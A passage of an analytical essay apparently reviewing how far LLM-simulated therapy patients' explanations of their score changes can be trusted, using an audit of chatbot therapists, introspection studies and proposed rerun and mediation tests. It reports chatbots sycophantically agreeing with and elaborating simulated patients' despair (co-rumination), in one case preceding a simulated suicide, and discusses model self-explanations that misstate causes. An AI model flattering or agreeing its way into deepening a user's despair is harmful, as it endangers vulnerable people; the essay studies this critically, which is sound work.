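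Mannekote and colleagues also put the model's stated beliefs into the prompt before it played. The correlation between those beliefs and the model's behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the 8-billion-parameter version, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma 2 27B. The Llama models' stated beliefs thus went from describing their behaviour poorly to describing it well once those beliefs were in the prompt. If the audit's program carries attributions forward, a mistaken attribution could come to look correct in the same way.

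But when the researchers slightly altered the beliefs before putting them in the prompt, the models' behaviour matched the altered versions poorly, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08, so the models were not simply following whatever belief they read. In a separate test, models forecast how much they would send over six rounds to a partner who always returned the same amount, and their errors mostly grew with each round. All three models are old, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers suggest that reasoning models might do better.

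In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play a paediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist, who examined a fictional child with sudden, severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors disagree about whether infections can cause such symptoms. The researchers' software lets them pause the simulation between appointments and privately ask a character what it believes and why, without adding the answer to the medical record. They can also replay the case with one thing changed.

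Changing only the form of the question changed the reported belief. When asked a multiple-choice question after the third appointment, the simulated paediatrician was at best neutral about an infectious cause. When the researchers had it list ten possible diagnoses first, it settled on a syndrome that infections can trigger. Neither answer is clearly the character's real belief. Similarly, a simulated patient might blame the therapist when asked for a cause in one sentence, but put the therapist third when asked to list ten.

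The characters often gave reasons that a real specialist might give, but some were wrong. The neurologist kept citing a 2008 study as evidence against an infectious cause, which Moore and colleagues say the study does not support. The researchers trace such habits to what the model has learned about each profession, but some may simply come from the characters' instructions. The sample persona for the paediatrician describes a 2008 paper as a reason for caution, so a character with that persona could cite the paper for that reason alone.

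The experiment came close to testing causal attribution, because the researchers controlled the causes. For example, they varied the order in which the specialists saw the child, and found that rheumatologists influenced the paediatrician most when they saw the child early. They also added a bulletin from a professional body to the prompt, after which every specialist except the neurologist became more open to an infectious cause. The paediatrician gave a justification each time, so the researchers could have checked whether it mentioned the bulletin or the rheumatologist. But their main results are the changes in belief, which do not show whether the justifications named the causes of those changes.

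### The missing test on simulated patients

No published study seems to have tested a simulated patient's explanation for a change in its score by removing the cause it names and checking whether the score still changes. Developers have measured other qualities. *PatientAct* (2026) rates its simulated clients on coherence, emotional authenticity, realism, how quickly they disclose information and how they resist. The simulator in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) also has to match the mix of actions that real clients take in counselling. A simulated patient could do well on all of these measures even if every reason it gave for a change was wrong.

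The nine reviewers of the audit's patients saw the attributions, because Steenstra and colleagues gave them the transcripts, the changing scores with the model's justifications, and the journals. None of the survey's eight questions was about whether a stated cause had produced the change, and the reviewers could not have known this without reruns.

Researchers who simulate people for social science have recognised the gap. *What People Almost Did* (2026) describes two teenagers who don't post something online. One drafts the post and worries about who will see it, while the other never considers posting. A simulation can reproduce the behaviour of both but get their reasons wrong. If it does, it won't help researchers decide whether stricter privacy settings would change anything. The paper calls measuring such errors an open research problem. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing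 LLM Social Simulators* (2026) proposes a test of whether the reasons given by real and simulated people support the same behaviour. That would help show whether the drinker's reasons resemble those of real drinkers, but not whether they explain the drinker's own scores.

Szeider's results apply best to the audit, because he tested the same model that plays the drinker. They make it likely that wording irrelevant to a patient's situation can change Gemini's scores. The other experiments show how an attribution can go wrong, such as by leaving out a cause or exaggerating one, but their percentages do not apply to the audit. The grid study, for example, does not show that 80–95% of the audit's attributions are rationalisations.

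The error rate in the audit probably depends on the therapist. The researchers instructed the harmful chatbot to evoke shame and to tell patients that they are selfish and will never change. If a patient's hopelessness rises after such a message and the model attributes the rise to the therapist, the attribution is very likely correct. Mistakes are more likely with ChatGPT or Gemini as the therapist, because their messages are milder and the persona or chance may account for more of the change. A test that pooled all the sessions would therefore make the attributions look more reliable than they are in the ChatGPT and Gemini sessions, which are the ones an engineer most wants to learn from.

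In the booklet sessions, an engineer could make an easy first check by counting how often the patients attribute a change to anything other than the booklet. The booklet's text is the same whatever the patient thinks or writes. If one patient's hopelessness rises after a passage and another's does not, the passage alone cannot explain the difference, which must come from the personas, the earlier course of the sessions or chance. If the patients almost never mention anything but the booklet, their explanations leave out part of the cause.

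A full test would require a practical number of reruns. An engineer could sample 200 attributions that blame or credit the therapist, then rerun each update 100 times with the original message and 100 times with the named feature replaced. These 40,000 updates would usually be enough to detect any cause that changes the result in at least 20% of reruns, and to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, the share of attributions that name such a cause. The audit itself involved at most 17,712 updates.

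## Whether a realistic patient would explain itself correctly

If a rerun shows that an attribution is wrong, the error could be a sign of realism, though an engineer will probably treat it as a fault in the simulator. Suppose a real drinker hears ordinary advice about cutting down and leaves feeling hopeless because he has slept badly for three nights, but blames the therapist. A simulation that correctly blamed the lack of sleep would portray him inaccurately.

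Steenstra and colleagues want the attribution to keep the patient coherent and to give readers a traceable cause. These aims conflict whenever a real person would be wrong about what changed them. Psychologists have disagreed for almost fifty years about how often that happens.

### How well people know what changed them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and feelings. When people explain a reaction, they pick a cause that seems likely to produce it, much as an onlooker would, and sincerely report it as the real one.

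One of their experiments is a backward test on people. They had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, some a version without a physical description of the baby, and some a version with neither. The cuts made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected the students. On a seven-point scale, the averages with and without each passage differed by less than 0.1. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the description had increased the emotional impact.

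The researchers then showed the missing passages to the students who had not read them and asked what effect the passages would have had. Their predictions closely matched the effects that the other students had reported, and both were wrong, so having read the passages gave students no advantage over guessing.

People also overlook the real causes of changes in themselves. In an earlier experiment by Storms and Nisbett, insomniacs took a placebo. Some believed that it would make them alert and speed up their heartbeat, and they reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, presumably because they blamed their restlessness on the pill rather than on their worries. Others believed that it would relax them, and they took 42% longer. Asked why they had slept better, people in the first group typically mentioned an exam that had gone well, or trouble with a girlfriend that seemed to be ending.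 Almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it. A clinician who read those answers in a patient's journal would have no reason to doubt them.

Sometimes people even reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who was either warm or cold. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold one found them irritating. These students denied that disliking him had affected their view of his accent, and said that his accent had made them dislike him. A patient who has come to dislike a therapist for some other reason could similarly believe that a harmless remark was the cause.

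People may not even notice that they have changed. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Goethals and Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. They then had a well-prepared student argue against those opinions in a group discussion. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it, and on average they remembered having opposed it all along. A real drinker whose hopelessness had risen over an hour might say he had always felt like this. The audit's agent can hardly make that mistake, because the program gives it the old score and asks it to explain the change.

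These experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have known the real cause and kept quiet to avoid looking foolish. In the best-known experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it mattered. But position may have been only one of several influences, so a shopper who gave another reason was not necessarily wrong.

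The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings experiment does not discredit introspection. Introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, but the researchers asked about the causes of that process. If this is right, the shoppers may have known what deciding was like for them. The objection doesn't support the drinker's attribution, though, because that is a claim about a cause.

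Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and is something people believe would have that effect. A drinker whose therapist calls him selfish would therefore be right to blame the insult. He would be much less reliable at identifying the cause if it were ten turns of slight dismissiveness, or a conversation that felt comforting but left him worse off.

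### Reasons for choices nobody made

Later experiments seemed to strengthen the case against self-knowledge. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the swap only 13% of the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). Otherwise they generally gave reasons for a choice they had not made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that these reasons did not differ significantly from reasons for real choices in how certain, specific or emotional they were. Researchers have since found the same effect, called choice blindness, in consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient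 for choice blindness to occur*.

But Grassi and colleagues doubt that people are as blind as this suggests. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose the better of two photographs on a computer. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer then showed them the one they had rejected. They pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they identified 83% of those they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped photographs, including the unreported ones. Of the ten participants who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway.

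Participants saw each photograph for five seconds, and there were eight swaps, more than in most such experiments, so they had a better chance of noticing than people watching a conjuring trick. The experiment therefore does not establish that Johansson's participants noticed too. It does show that people will knowingly give a false reason when the situation seems to call for one. Patients may do the same with a therapist they don't want to offend. This would not excuse a false attribution in the audit, because the therapist never sees the audit. A realistic patient who was only being polite would have a correct attribution in the log and an evasive reply in the transcript.

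The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In three of their five studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes (for homes, these included size, kitchen quality and traffic). They then stated how much each attribute had influenced their choices, and the researchers used the choices to estimate its actual influence. The correlation between stated and estimated influence averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

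Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice they made, so they were not just guessing as an onlooker would. They also did better than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had weighed all of them or used a shortcut. Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, which only 40% of these participants did. Someone who correctly described using a shortcut could have seemed mistaken.

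These results are hard to apply to therapy. The participants had a list of the possible causes, and they reported a rule that covered 100 similar choices. A patient has to explain one change of feeling in the middle of a conversation, without a list. That is more like reading about the drowned baby than choosing a flat. Even if the drinker is right that dismissive people generally make him lose hope, he could be wrong that this is what happened on Tuesday afternoon.

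So a realistic patient would be right about some causes and wrong about others, but not every wrong attribution would be realistic. People favour obvious causes that fit common beliefs and miss dull ones, such as an item's position on a table. A language model has learned those beliefs from human writing and may well repeat this pattern, but it also makes errors for reasons that don't apply to people. For example, it might blame the therapist because the prompt requires a cause and the therapist's message is the latest text in it, and its answer could be identical to that of a man who resents being told to stop drinking.

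### How patients assign causes to harm in treatment

Psychotherapy researchers have to ask about causes, because bad things happen to patients that have nothing to do with their treatment. Steenstra and colleagues describe a classification with three terms. An unwanted event is anything burdensome that happens during treatment. An adverse treatment reaction is a side effect of treatment that the therapist carried out correctly, and a malpractice reaction is harm from a therapist's error. A patient can report the event, but placing it in one of the other two categories requires judging what caused it and whether the therapist did anything wrong.

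In the Negative Effects Questionnaire, patients pick out the bad effects they have experienced from a list, rate how badly each one affected them, and judge whether the treatment or other circumstances probably caused it. The UE-ATR checklist ("unwanted event to adverse treatment reaction") is for therapists, who note every unwanted event, whatever its cause, before rating how likely it is that the treatment was responsible. Steenstra and colleagues drew on both instruments for the audit's list of adverse outcomes. Their simulated patients make a more detailed version of the same causal judgement, dividing blame between therapist, treatment, self and circumstances.

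Estimates of how often human therapy has adverse effects range from 3% to over 50%, depending on the definition and the method of assessment. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often patients name the right cause. Measuring this would be very hard, because nobody can observe the same patient over the same months both with and without the treatment.

A randomized trial can check patients' explanations as a group. Suppose 30 of 100 treated patients report sleeping worse and all 30 blame the treatment, while 25 of 100 people on a waiting list also report sleeping worse. If the treatment did not improve anyone's sleep, it caused only about 5 of the 30 cases. About 25 patients therefore blamed it wrongly, but the trial does not show which ones. With simulated patients, an engineer can check an individual explanation by rerunning the case.

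A patient's mistaken belief still matters, because someone who wrongly blames the therapist may stop coming, complain, or refuse help the next time. A simulation that predicted whom patients would blame could help people anticipate these reactions even if the blame was often undeserved, but it wouldn't help an engineer work out what to repair.

### Clients who do not understand themselves

Most simulated patients are probably too good at explaining themselves. The designer gives the model a clinical description that connects the patient's history, beliefs and habits, and the model can repeat those connections in the patient's voice. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Caught in the Heart*, note that real clients often seek help before they can give a coherent account of what is wrong. In their simulator, Pandora, clients' own explanations are deliberately narrower than the case material.

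In one of their examples, a client has a lasting tendency to belittle their own achievements. A conventional simulator might have the client say so outright. A client who is only starting to notice the tendency would be more likely to mention only that praise makes them uncomfortable.

Pandora first classifies the therapist's message and notes missed opportunities, such as a failure to acknowledge a feeling. Fixed rules then adjust twelve scores, including trust, perceived safety, defensiveness and insight. Next, the program writes a subjective appraisal (what the experience means to the client) and an attribution (how the client currently explains it). Depending on the scores, the attribution can be confined to immediate events, offer a tentative idea about a relationship, or connect the experience to an underlying belief. The program has the complete case material throughout, and only the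 client's understanding is limited. Finally, the program plans the content and wording of the reply, and a language model writes it.

In the main example, the client is worried because a supervisor has not answered a message. The therapist fails to acknowledge the feeling, so the client's perceived safety falls and defensiveness rises. The client then guesses about the supervisor, saying, "Maybe he's upset with me, or I said something wrong." The client doesn't mention the therapist's omission and may not have noticed it, but the program has recorded both the omission and the fall in safety.

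The audit's patients are far more articulate. In a passage that a reviewer singled out, one of them reflected on a sympathetic therapist, "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness", and added that the therapist had not challenged the belief that things were terrible. This is an excellent description of co-rumination, in which two people repeatedly go over a problem without looking for a way out, and it is exactly what an engineer would want to know. But a person who saw so clearly that agreement was harming them would be in less danger from it. Someone caught up in co-rumination would probably find the conversation comforting and be unable to say why they felt worse afterwards.

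Pandora suggests a way to meet both demands by separating the simulated drinker's private belief from the engineer's record. The belief could be vague, mistaken or missing, and would shape what the drinker writes next. The record would state what raised the score, and reruns could test whether it is correct.

Xiao and colleagues designed their evaluation to test whether clients sound human and reveal things at a realistic pace, not to test this use. They compared Pandora with five other simulators on 115 cases, 97 of them Chinese. Four evaluators read single utterances from 45 of these cases and judged whether each sounded like AI. They said yes in 7.2% of judgements for Pandora, compared with 43.3% to 67.2% for the other simulators and 4.4% for the original dialogues.

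The difference is large, but all four evaluators co-wrote the paper. They had not seen the original dialogues, but the researchers cannot rule out that some of them looked up which system had written what, because the software did not record lookups. Some of the original dialogues also contain reconstructed or generated text, so 4.4% is not a reliable figure for real people.

The narrower attributions also explain little of the improvement, most of which came from the choice of words. When the researchers removed the step that plans the wording but kept the attributions, the rate rose from 7.2% to 35.6%, not far below the best of the other simulators. The researchers did not test the attributions separately, or compare them with what real clients understood about themselves at the same point in therapy.

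### What the audit's checks of realism measured

Steenstra and colleagues checked their patients in two ways. First, the nine reviewers assessed 30 first sessions. Six were professionals and three were graduate students, and all had experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorders. Each read three or four sessions and rated eight statements about each session from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

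The composite score was 3.77, significantly above the neutral 3. Ratings ranged from 3.47, for whether the patient could be mistaken for a real one, to 4.27, for whether the adverse events and the journal made clinical sense. In interviews, some reviewers complained that the language was theatrical, which one compared to "a dramatic Disney movie", or that patients who were supposed to be ready for change sounded hopeless. They were much happier with the attributions. One liked that the therapist's actions appeared among the causes, "because we know that it was very obvious that it was triggering or unhelpful".

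That remark shows that the reviewers could judge only how plausible an attribution was. The reviewer had read the transcript, concluded that the therapist had done harm, and approved of an attribution that matched this conclusion. Similarly, students in the Updike experiment who had read the crib passage gave the same answer as those who had only imagined reading it, because they shared beliefs about what moves people. A clinician and a language model probably share many such beliefs too, so they would often agree even if the attributions were wrong about the scores.

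The reviewers' approval is some evidence of realism, because the patients would have been hard to defend as realistic if experienced clinicians had found their attributions bizarre. But there were only nine reviewers, and the average doesn't show how much reviewers or sessions differed. The reviewers also saw only first sessions, so they could not judge how the patients explained harm that had built up over several weeks.

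In the second check, each of the 15 simulated patients filled in standard clinical questionnaires, and the researchers compared the answers with the patient's assigned characteristics. Rank correlations for the ten constructs ranged from 0.61 for negative core beliefs to 0.98 for feeling like a burden and for feeling cut off from others, with hopelessness at 0.97. Steenstra and colleagues take this as strong evidence of validity.

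But the prompt for each questionnaire contained the patient's full description and all ten scores, with an instruction to answer as that person would. A model told that its character's hopelessness is 5 only has to follow that instruction to agree that the future looks dark. The same check found perfect agreement on the patients' names and ages, for the same reason. Any capable model that followed the prompt was almost certain to produce a high correlation, whether or not real people with those histories would feel that way.

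The check shows that the model uses the labels roughly as clinicians do. If it had confused distress tolerance with distress, for example, the correlation would have been negative. For preoccupation with alcohol, the correlation was only 0.65, so a 4 on that scale may not mean quite what the corresponding questionnaire measures. For depression, the patients were in nearly the right order of severity (0.87) but often in the wrong clinical category.

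None of this tests the attributions, because the patients filled in these questionnaires with their starting scores in the prompt, before any therapist had written to them and so before there was any change to explain. In a more demanding check, the researchers could give a model only the description and the transcript of a session, without the scores, and have it fill in the hopelessness questionnaire as the patient. They could then see whether the answers matched the score that the simulation had reached. This would show whether the score follows from the conversation, but not which part of the conversation was responsible.

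### Do simulated reasons resemble human ones?

The reviewers had no real patient's reasons to compare with the simulated ones. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, from July 2026, compares real and simulated reasons for a much simpler decision, whether to buy a sunscreen. 94 Indian women aged 22 to 40 read about three sunscreens: an Ayurvedic one for 499 rupees, one formulated by dermatologists for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each one, then wrote down why.

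A language model without access to the ratings sorted the women's written reasons into seven types, such as price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin. It marked each type as a reason for buying, a reason against, or absent. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings of women it had not been trained on. When the model used only the women's backgrounds, their habits and the product descriptions, its predictions were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding the women's reasons reduced the error to 0.625.

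Next, for 30 difficult cases, the researchers had a language model infer each woman's likely reasons from her background, her habits and the product description, then fed those reasons to the same statistical model.

| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error in points, 30 difficult cases |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Another case's, assigned at random | 1.853 |
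| Simulated | 2.276 |

The simulated reasons were worse than no reasons, and worse even than another person's reasons. Only about a fifth of the model's reasons were ones the woman had given. The model mostly repeated the product's selling points. For example, one woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a model in her place might count the natural ingredients in the product's favour because the description presents them as an advantage.

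A simulated drinker might make the same kind of mistake with a therapist's message. If the message sounds warm, the model could attribute a fall in hopelessness to the warmth, even though the drinker it is playing distrusts warm people. The persona is supposed to prevent this, and the audit's personas are much more detailed than the facts available about the women.

The study is small and covers one kind of product in one country. The researchers chose the 30 cases because they were difficult, so 2.276 is not a typical error. People might also do badly at guessing a stranger's reasons from her age, city and sunscreen habits, but the study didn't test this. Both authors work at a company, Kairosity, so it would help if an independent group repeated the test.

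The women also wrote their reasons after giving their ratings. Someone who has just rated a sunscreen 2 out of 5 will look for something wrong with it, and whatever she writes will help to predict the 2 even if it did not cause it. The authors acknowledge this and do not claim that the reasons produced the ratings. A similar study could ask real drinkers to read a therapist's messages, rate their own hopelessness and explain any change. Researchers could then compare these explanations with those of simulated drinkers given the same histories. If the explanations matched, the simulation would have captured what drinkers say about themselves, including their mistakes.

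## Tracing benefit and harm through the explanations

The audit by Steenstra and colleagues illustrates how much the explanations can reveal about harm. It counts how often the simulated patients came to harm with each therapist and describes how some of that harm happened.

### What happened to the patients

Each of the six therapists met the same 30 simulated patients. Steenstra and colleagues created these patients from 15 personas by running most of them two or three times, with more runs for the more common types of drinker. Each of the 180 pairings was planned to have four weekly sessions, for a total of 720. Only 369 took place, because the program cancelled a pairing's remaining sessions if the patient dropped out or died in the simulated week after a session.

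All 30 of the harmful chatbot's patients dropped out after one session, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. For the other five therapists, they added up the adverse outcomes, such as relapses and suicide attempts, over the whole course of treatment. ChatGPT without counselling instructions ("ChatGPT Basic") had the fewest, with 217. Gemini with instructions for motivational interviewing ("Gemini MI") had 262, Character.AI's "Psychologist" had 268, and ChatGPT with the same instructions as Gemini ("ChatGPT MI") had 362. The booklet had the most, with 489.

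The researchers had not expected the instructions to make ChatGPT worse. They suggest that a model told to play a therapist prioritizes the demands of the role, such as reflecting feelings and asking open questions, over the caution it learned in general training. The role may also have caused more friction with patients. Both versions of ChatGPT use the same model, so if they really differ in safety, the instructions are responsible.

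The patients' progress fits this explanation. Before each session, the patients filled in a questionnaire about their recovery. Their scores improved significantly with ChatGPT Basic and Gemini MI, hardly changed with ChatGPT MI and Character.AI, and got worse with the booklet.

### Patients who leave early

A simpler explanation for the ranking is that a patient who drops out after the first session has only one simulated week in which something can go wrong, while a patient who stays has four. A therapist who drives patients away early could therefore end up with a low total.

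The published tables allow a rough check. They compare each therapist with the harmful chatbot after session one on a logarithmic scale. ChatGPT Basic's coefficient for dropouts is −0.57, so it had e^−0.57 ≈ 0.57 times the harmful chatbot's 30 dropouts, or about 17. The same calculation gives whole or very nearly whole numbers for the other therapists.

| Therapist | Adverse outcomes, all sessions | Dropouts after session one, of 30 | Adverse outcomes after session one, compared with the harmful chatbot |
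|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 217 | 17 | 27% fewer |
| Gemini MI | 262 | 12 | 26% fewer |
| Character.AI | 268 | 13 | 27% fewer |
| ChatGPT MI | 362 | 8 | 18% fewer |
| Booklet | 489 | 2 | 32% fewer |

Therapists that lost more patients after session one had fewer adverse outcomes in total. The only exception is the pair Gemini MI and Character.AI, which differ by just one dropout and six adverse outcomes.

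After session one, when every therapist had seen 30 patients for one week each, the booklet had the fewest adverse outcomes instead of the most. ChatGPT MI had about 13% more than ChatGPT Basic, compared with 67% more over the whole course, and the 13% difference could easily be due to chance.

Working back from the coefficients and their p-values gives roughly 140 adverse outcomes after session one for ChatGPT Basic, 130 for the booklet and 195 for the harmful chatbot. All the later weeks together would then have added only about 75 for ChatGPT Basic but about 360 for the booklet. The harmful chatbot's patients had no later sessions, so roughly 195 would also be its total for the whole course. It would therefore have ranked first for safety, although the researchers had instructed it to shame its patients.

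This is an inference from the tables, and Steenstra and colleagues do not discuss it. They found no significant differences in dropout among the five therapists, which seems to contradict it. But they compared total dropouts over the whole course, so a patient who left after session one counted the same as one who left after session three, although the second had three times as long for things to go wrong. If most patients eventually leave, the totals can be similar even when the timing is very different. After session one alone, the difference between 17 dropouts and 2 is much too large to be due to chance.

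The researchers did allow for early dropout elsewhere. They used only the first session to compare the other therapists with the harmful chatbot. Oddly, the harmful chatbot's patients had fewer suicidal crises than the others, and the researchers suggest that these patients left before they could express that much distress.

A fairer ranking would compare rates per week. If Y is a patient's number of adverse outcomes and n the number of weeks simulated, the model is

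E[Y] = n × e^(α + β)

where e^α is the weekly rate with a reference therapist and β is the effect of having a different one. Even this would not remove the problem entirely, because patients who stay may differ from those who leave. The same is true of the progress scores, since only patients who came back filled in the questionnaire again. ChatGPT Basic's patients may have seemed to improve partly because the most hopeless ones had gone.

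It is also unclear whether the totals, defined as events "attributed to therapy", include events that the patients blamed on something else. The published description of the method has no step that discards such events. The five therapists' patients had 1,598 adverse outcomes in 339 sessions, so if only events blamed on therapy counted, the patients blamed it for nearly five a week. It is more likely that every event counted, in which case the attributions had no effect on the ranking, but checking the scoring code would settle this.

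### Sharing the patient's despair

The audit's most detailed account of harm concerns severe psychological decompensation, in which a patient loses touch with reality or feels detached from themselves. Character.AI had 13 such crises, ChatGPT MI 12, ChatGPT Basic 7, the booklet 4 and Gemini MI 2. The booklet had few crises even though almost all its patients stayed after session one, so early dropout does not explain this order. A booklet cannot reply to what a patient writes, so the conversation itself may contribute to the crises. The counts are probably too low, since the crisis-detection model detected only 7 of 10 examples of decompensation taken from Reddit.

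Steenstra and colleagues read the transcripts of these crises and concluded that the main cause was co-rumination. Chatbots are prone to it because their training rewards them for being helpful, which often leads them to agree with the user. In the audit, the chatbot joined the patient in elaborating images of despair until the images seemed to become real to the patient.

In one exchange, a patient compares their life to being trapped in a flooded mine, and Character.AI suggests feeling along the walls for a way out. The patient answers that the rock is smooth, then that their fingers are broken, and finally that there is no "me" left to feel anything. In a second, a patient describes their mind as a torture machine. The chatbot calls this "an excellent metaphor" and agrees that the machine runs because the patient's heart keeps beating. The patient asks whether the only way to turn it off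 is to stop the heart. In a third, the patient describes themselves as a bad tool that their father threw away, and the chatbot expands on how worthless the father thought they were. The patient died by suicide after that session.

These transcripts are nearly all the evidence for the account. Steenstra and colleagues quote only one explanation by a patient in support, the remark about a conversation that felt validating but confirmed the patient's hopelessness. It fits the account very well, but they do not connect it to any of the three exchanges.

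The chatbot's last message to the patient who died is ambiguous. In it, the chatbot tells the patient that they are not worth fixing "in his eyes", meaning the father's, and that they are going to break again. The researchers think the chatbot has taken on the abuser's voice. A more charitable reader might see a clumsy attempt to show the patient that this was only the father's opinion. An attribution from the patient could at least have shown which way the model read the message when it played the patient.

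The transcripts also show that the chatbot was only partly responsible. In the mine, it keeps proposing ways out, however useless, and the patient blocks them. One of the clinical reviewers described such sessions as two AIs stuck in a loop. A patient played by a different model or by a human might have changed the subject.

Another weakness is that the researchers looked for the cause only in sessions where a crisis had occurred. If chatbots co-ruminated just as often in sessions without a crisis, co-rumination would not explain why some patients broke down and others did not. To check this, someone who did not know how each session ended could count the co-rumination in both kinds of session.

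### From one sentence to a real patient

Imagine that the log contained an attribution for the patient with the torture machine. Hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, the model writes "Therapist agreed that my mind tortures me", and the patient attempts suicide that week. A reader who concludes that such agreement endangers real patients has accepted four premises:

1. The chatbot's message raised the score.
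2. The attribution correctly names what it was about the message that raised it.
3. The higher score led to the suicide attempt.
4. What holds in the simulation also holds for patients.

The audit shows that therapists affect what happens to their simulated patients. The therapists all started with the same 30 patients, and after session one the harmful chatbot's patients had significantly more adverse outcomes than those of every other therapist except ChatGPT MI, where the difference narrowly missed significance. But this comparison is between whole sessions. To show that one message raised one score, an engineer would have to rerun the update with a different message, and Steenstra and colleagues do not report doing so.

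Whether the attribution names the right feature is even less certain, because models' explanations of themselves often leave out or exaggerate causes. In this example, the chatbot agreed with the patient, developed the metaphor and failed to offer another view, all in the same message, but the attribution mentions only the agreement. If the failure to offer another view raised the score, an engineer who made the chatbot less agreeable might produce one that disputes the details of the torture machine for twenty turns without offering another view, and does just as much damage.

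The link from the score to the suicide attempt comes largely from the audit's design. Before running the audit, Steenstra and colleagues listed the constructs that predict each adverse outcome. For example, hopelessness, feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from others predict suicide, while craving and preoccupation with alcohol predict relapse. These links reflect what psychologists believe about people. The model that writes the patient's week has the scores in its prompt, and it has learned from human writing that hopeless people are more likely to attempt suicide. It will therefore probably write events that follow this pattern even if its instructions do not mention the link.

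If hopeless patients in the audit attempted suicide more often, this would therefore not be a discovery about hopelessness, because part of the mechanism was built into the simulation from the start. The simulation could still show which chatbots raise hopelessness, and anyone who accepts the link on other grounds could draw their own conclusions. *SimAI* (2026) also builds links between thoughts, emotions and behaviour into its simulated patients, but as an explicit network that a reader can inspect.

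The score may not be why the model chose a suicide attempt. The model also reads the full transcript, and a conversation about switching off a torture machine might lead it to write an attempt whether the score is 5 or 2. If so, even a perfect explanation of why the score rose would not explain the attempt.

The simulated patients faced implausibly high risks compared with real ones. Among the 150 pairings with the five main therapists, there were 13 suicides within four weeks: four each with Character.AI and the booklet, three with ChatGPT Basic, and one each with ChatGPT MI and Gemini MI. The researchers had chosen the mix of personas to represent people with alcohol problems in general, but no ordinary alcohol treatment service loses nearly 9% of its patients to suicide in a month. These percentages clearly do not apply to people, though a simulation that exaggerates every risk could still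 rank the chatbots correctly.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to find a mechanism is to change one of the therapist's behaviours and keep the others the same. The comparison between ChatGPT Basic and ChatGPT MI does not do this, because the instructions for ChatGPT MI changed how it asked questions, reflected feelings and assessed risk at once.

Weilnhammer and colleagues came closer in their tests with simulated vulnerable users. When they replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the exchanges that followed were safer, the University of Oxford reports. The effect lasted five more turns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The researchers measured the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's state of mind, so the result does not show that anyone felt better. It suggests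 that a spiral like the one in the mine could be stopped early.

To test co-rumination, an engineer could copy a session at the point where the patient first mentions the mine and continue each copy with a different reply. One reply might be warm and stay inside the metaphor, another might be equally warm but ask what has happened this week, and a third might stay inside the metaphor without warmth. If the patient deteriorated only after the replies that stayed inside the metaphor, elaborating the metaphor would be the problem. If the patient deteriorated mainly after the cold reply, warmth would matter more. The engineer could then check whether the patients had attributed their deterioration to the right cause.

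This would show which behaviour causes harm, but not whether the harm passes through hopelessness. Mediation analysis addresses that question by dividing an effect into the part that goes through some intermediate step, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Let Y(t, m) be the share of reruns in which the patient attempts suicide when the model that writes the week receives transcript t and scores m. A value of 1 means that the transcript or scores come from a session with co-rumination, and 0 that they come from a copy in which the therapist redirected the patient. Then

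Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

The left side is the whole effect of co-rumination. The first bracket is the part that passes through the scores, and the second is the part that comes straight from the transcript.

Suppose the patient attempts suicide in 40% of reruns after co-rumination and 10% after redirection. Suppose also that the rate is 35% when the engineer combines the co-ruminating transcript with the scores from the redirected session. Of the total effect of 30 percentage points, 5 pass through the scores and 25 come directly from the transcript. The rise in hopelessness would then mostly reflect the harm and do little to cause it.

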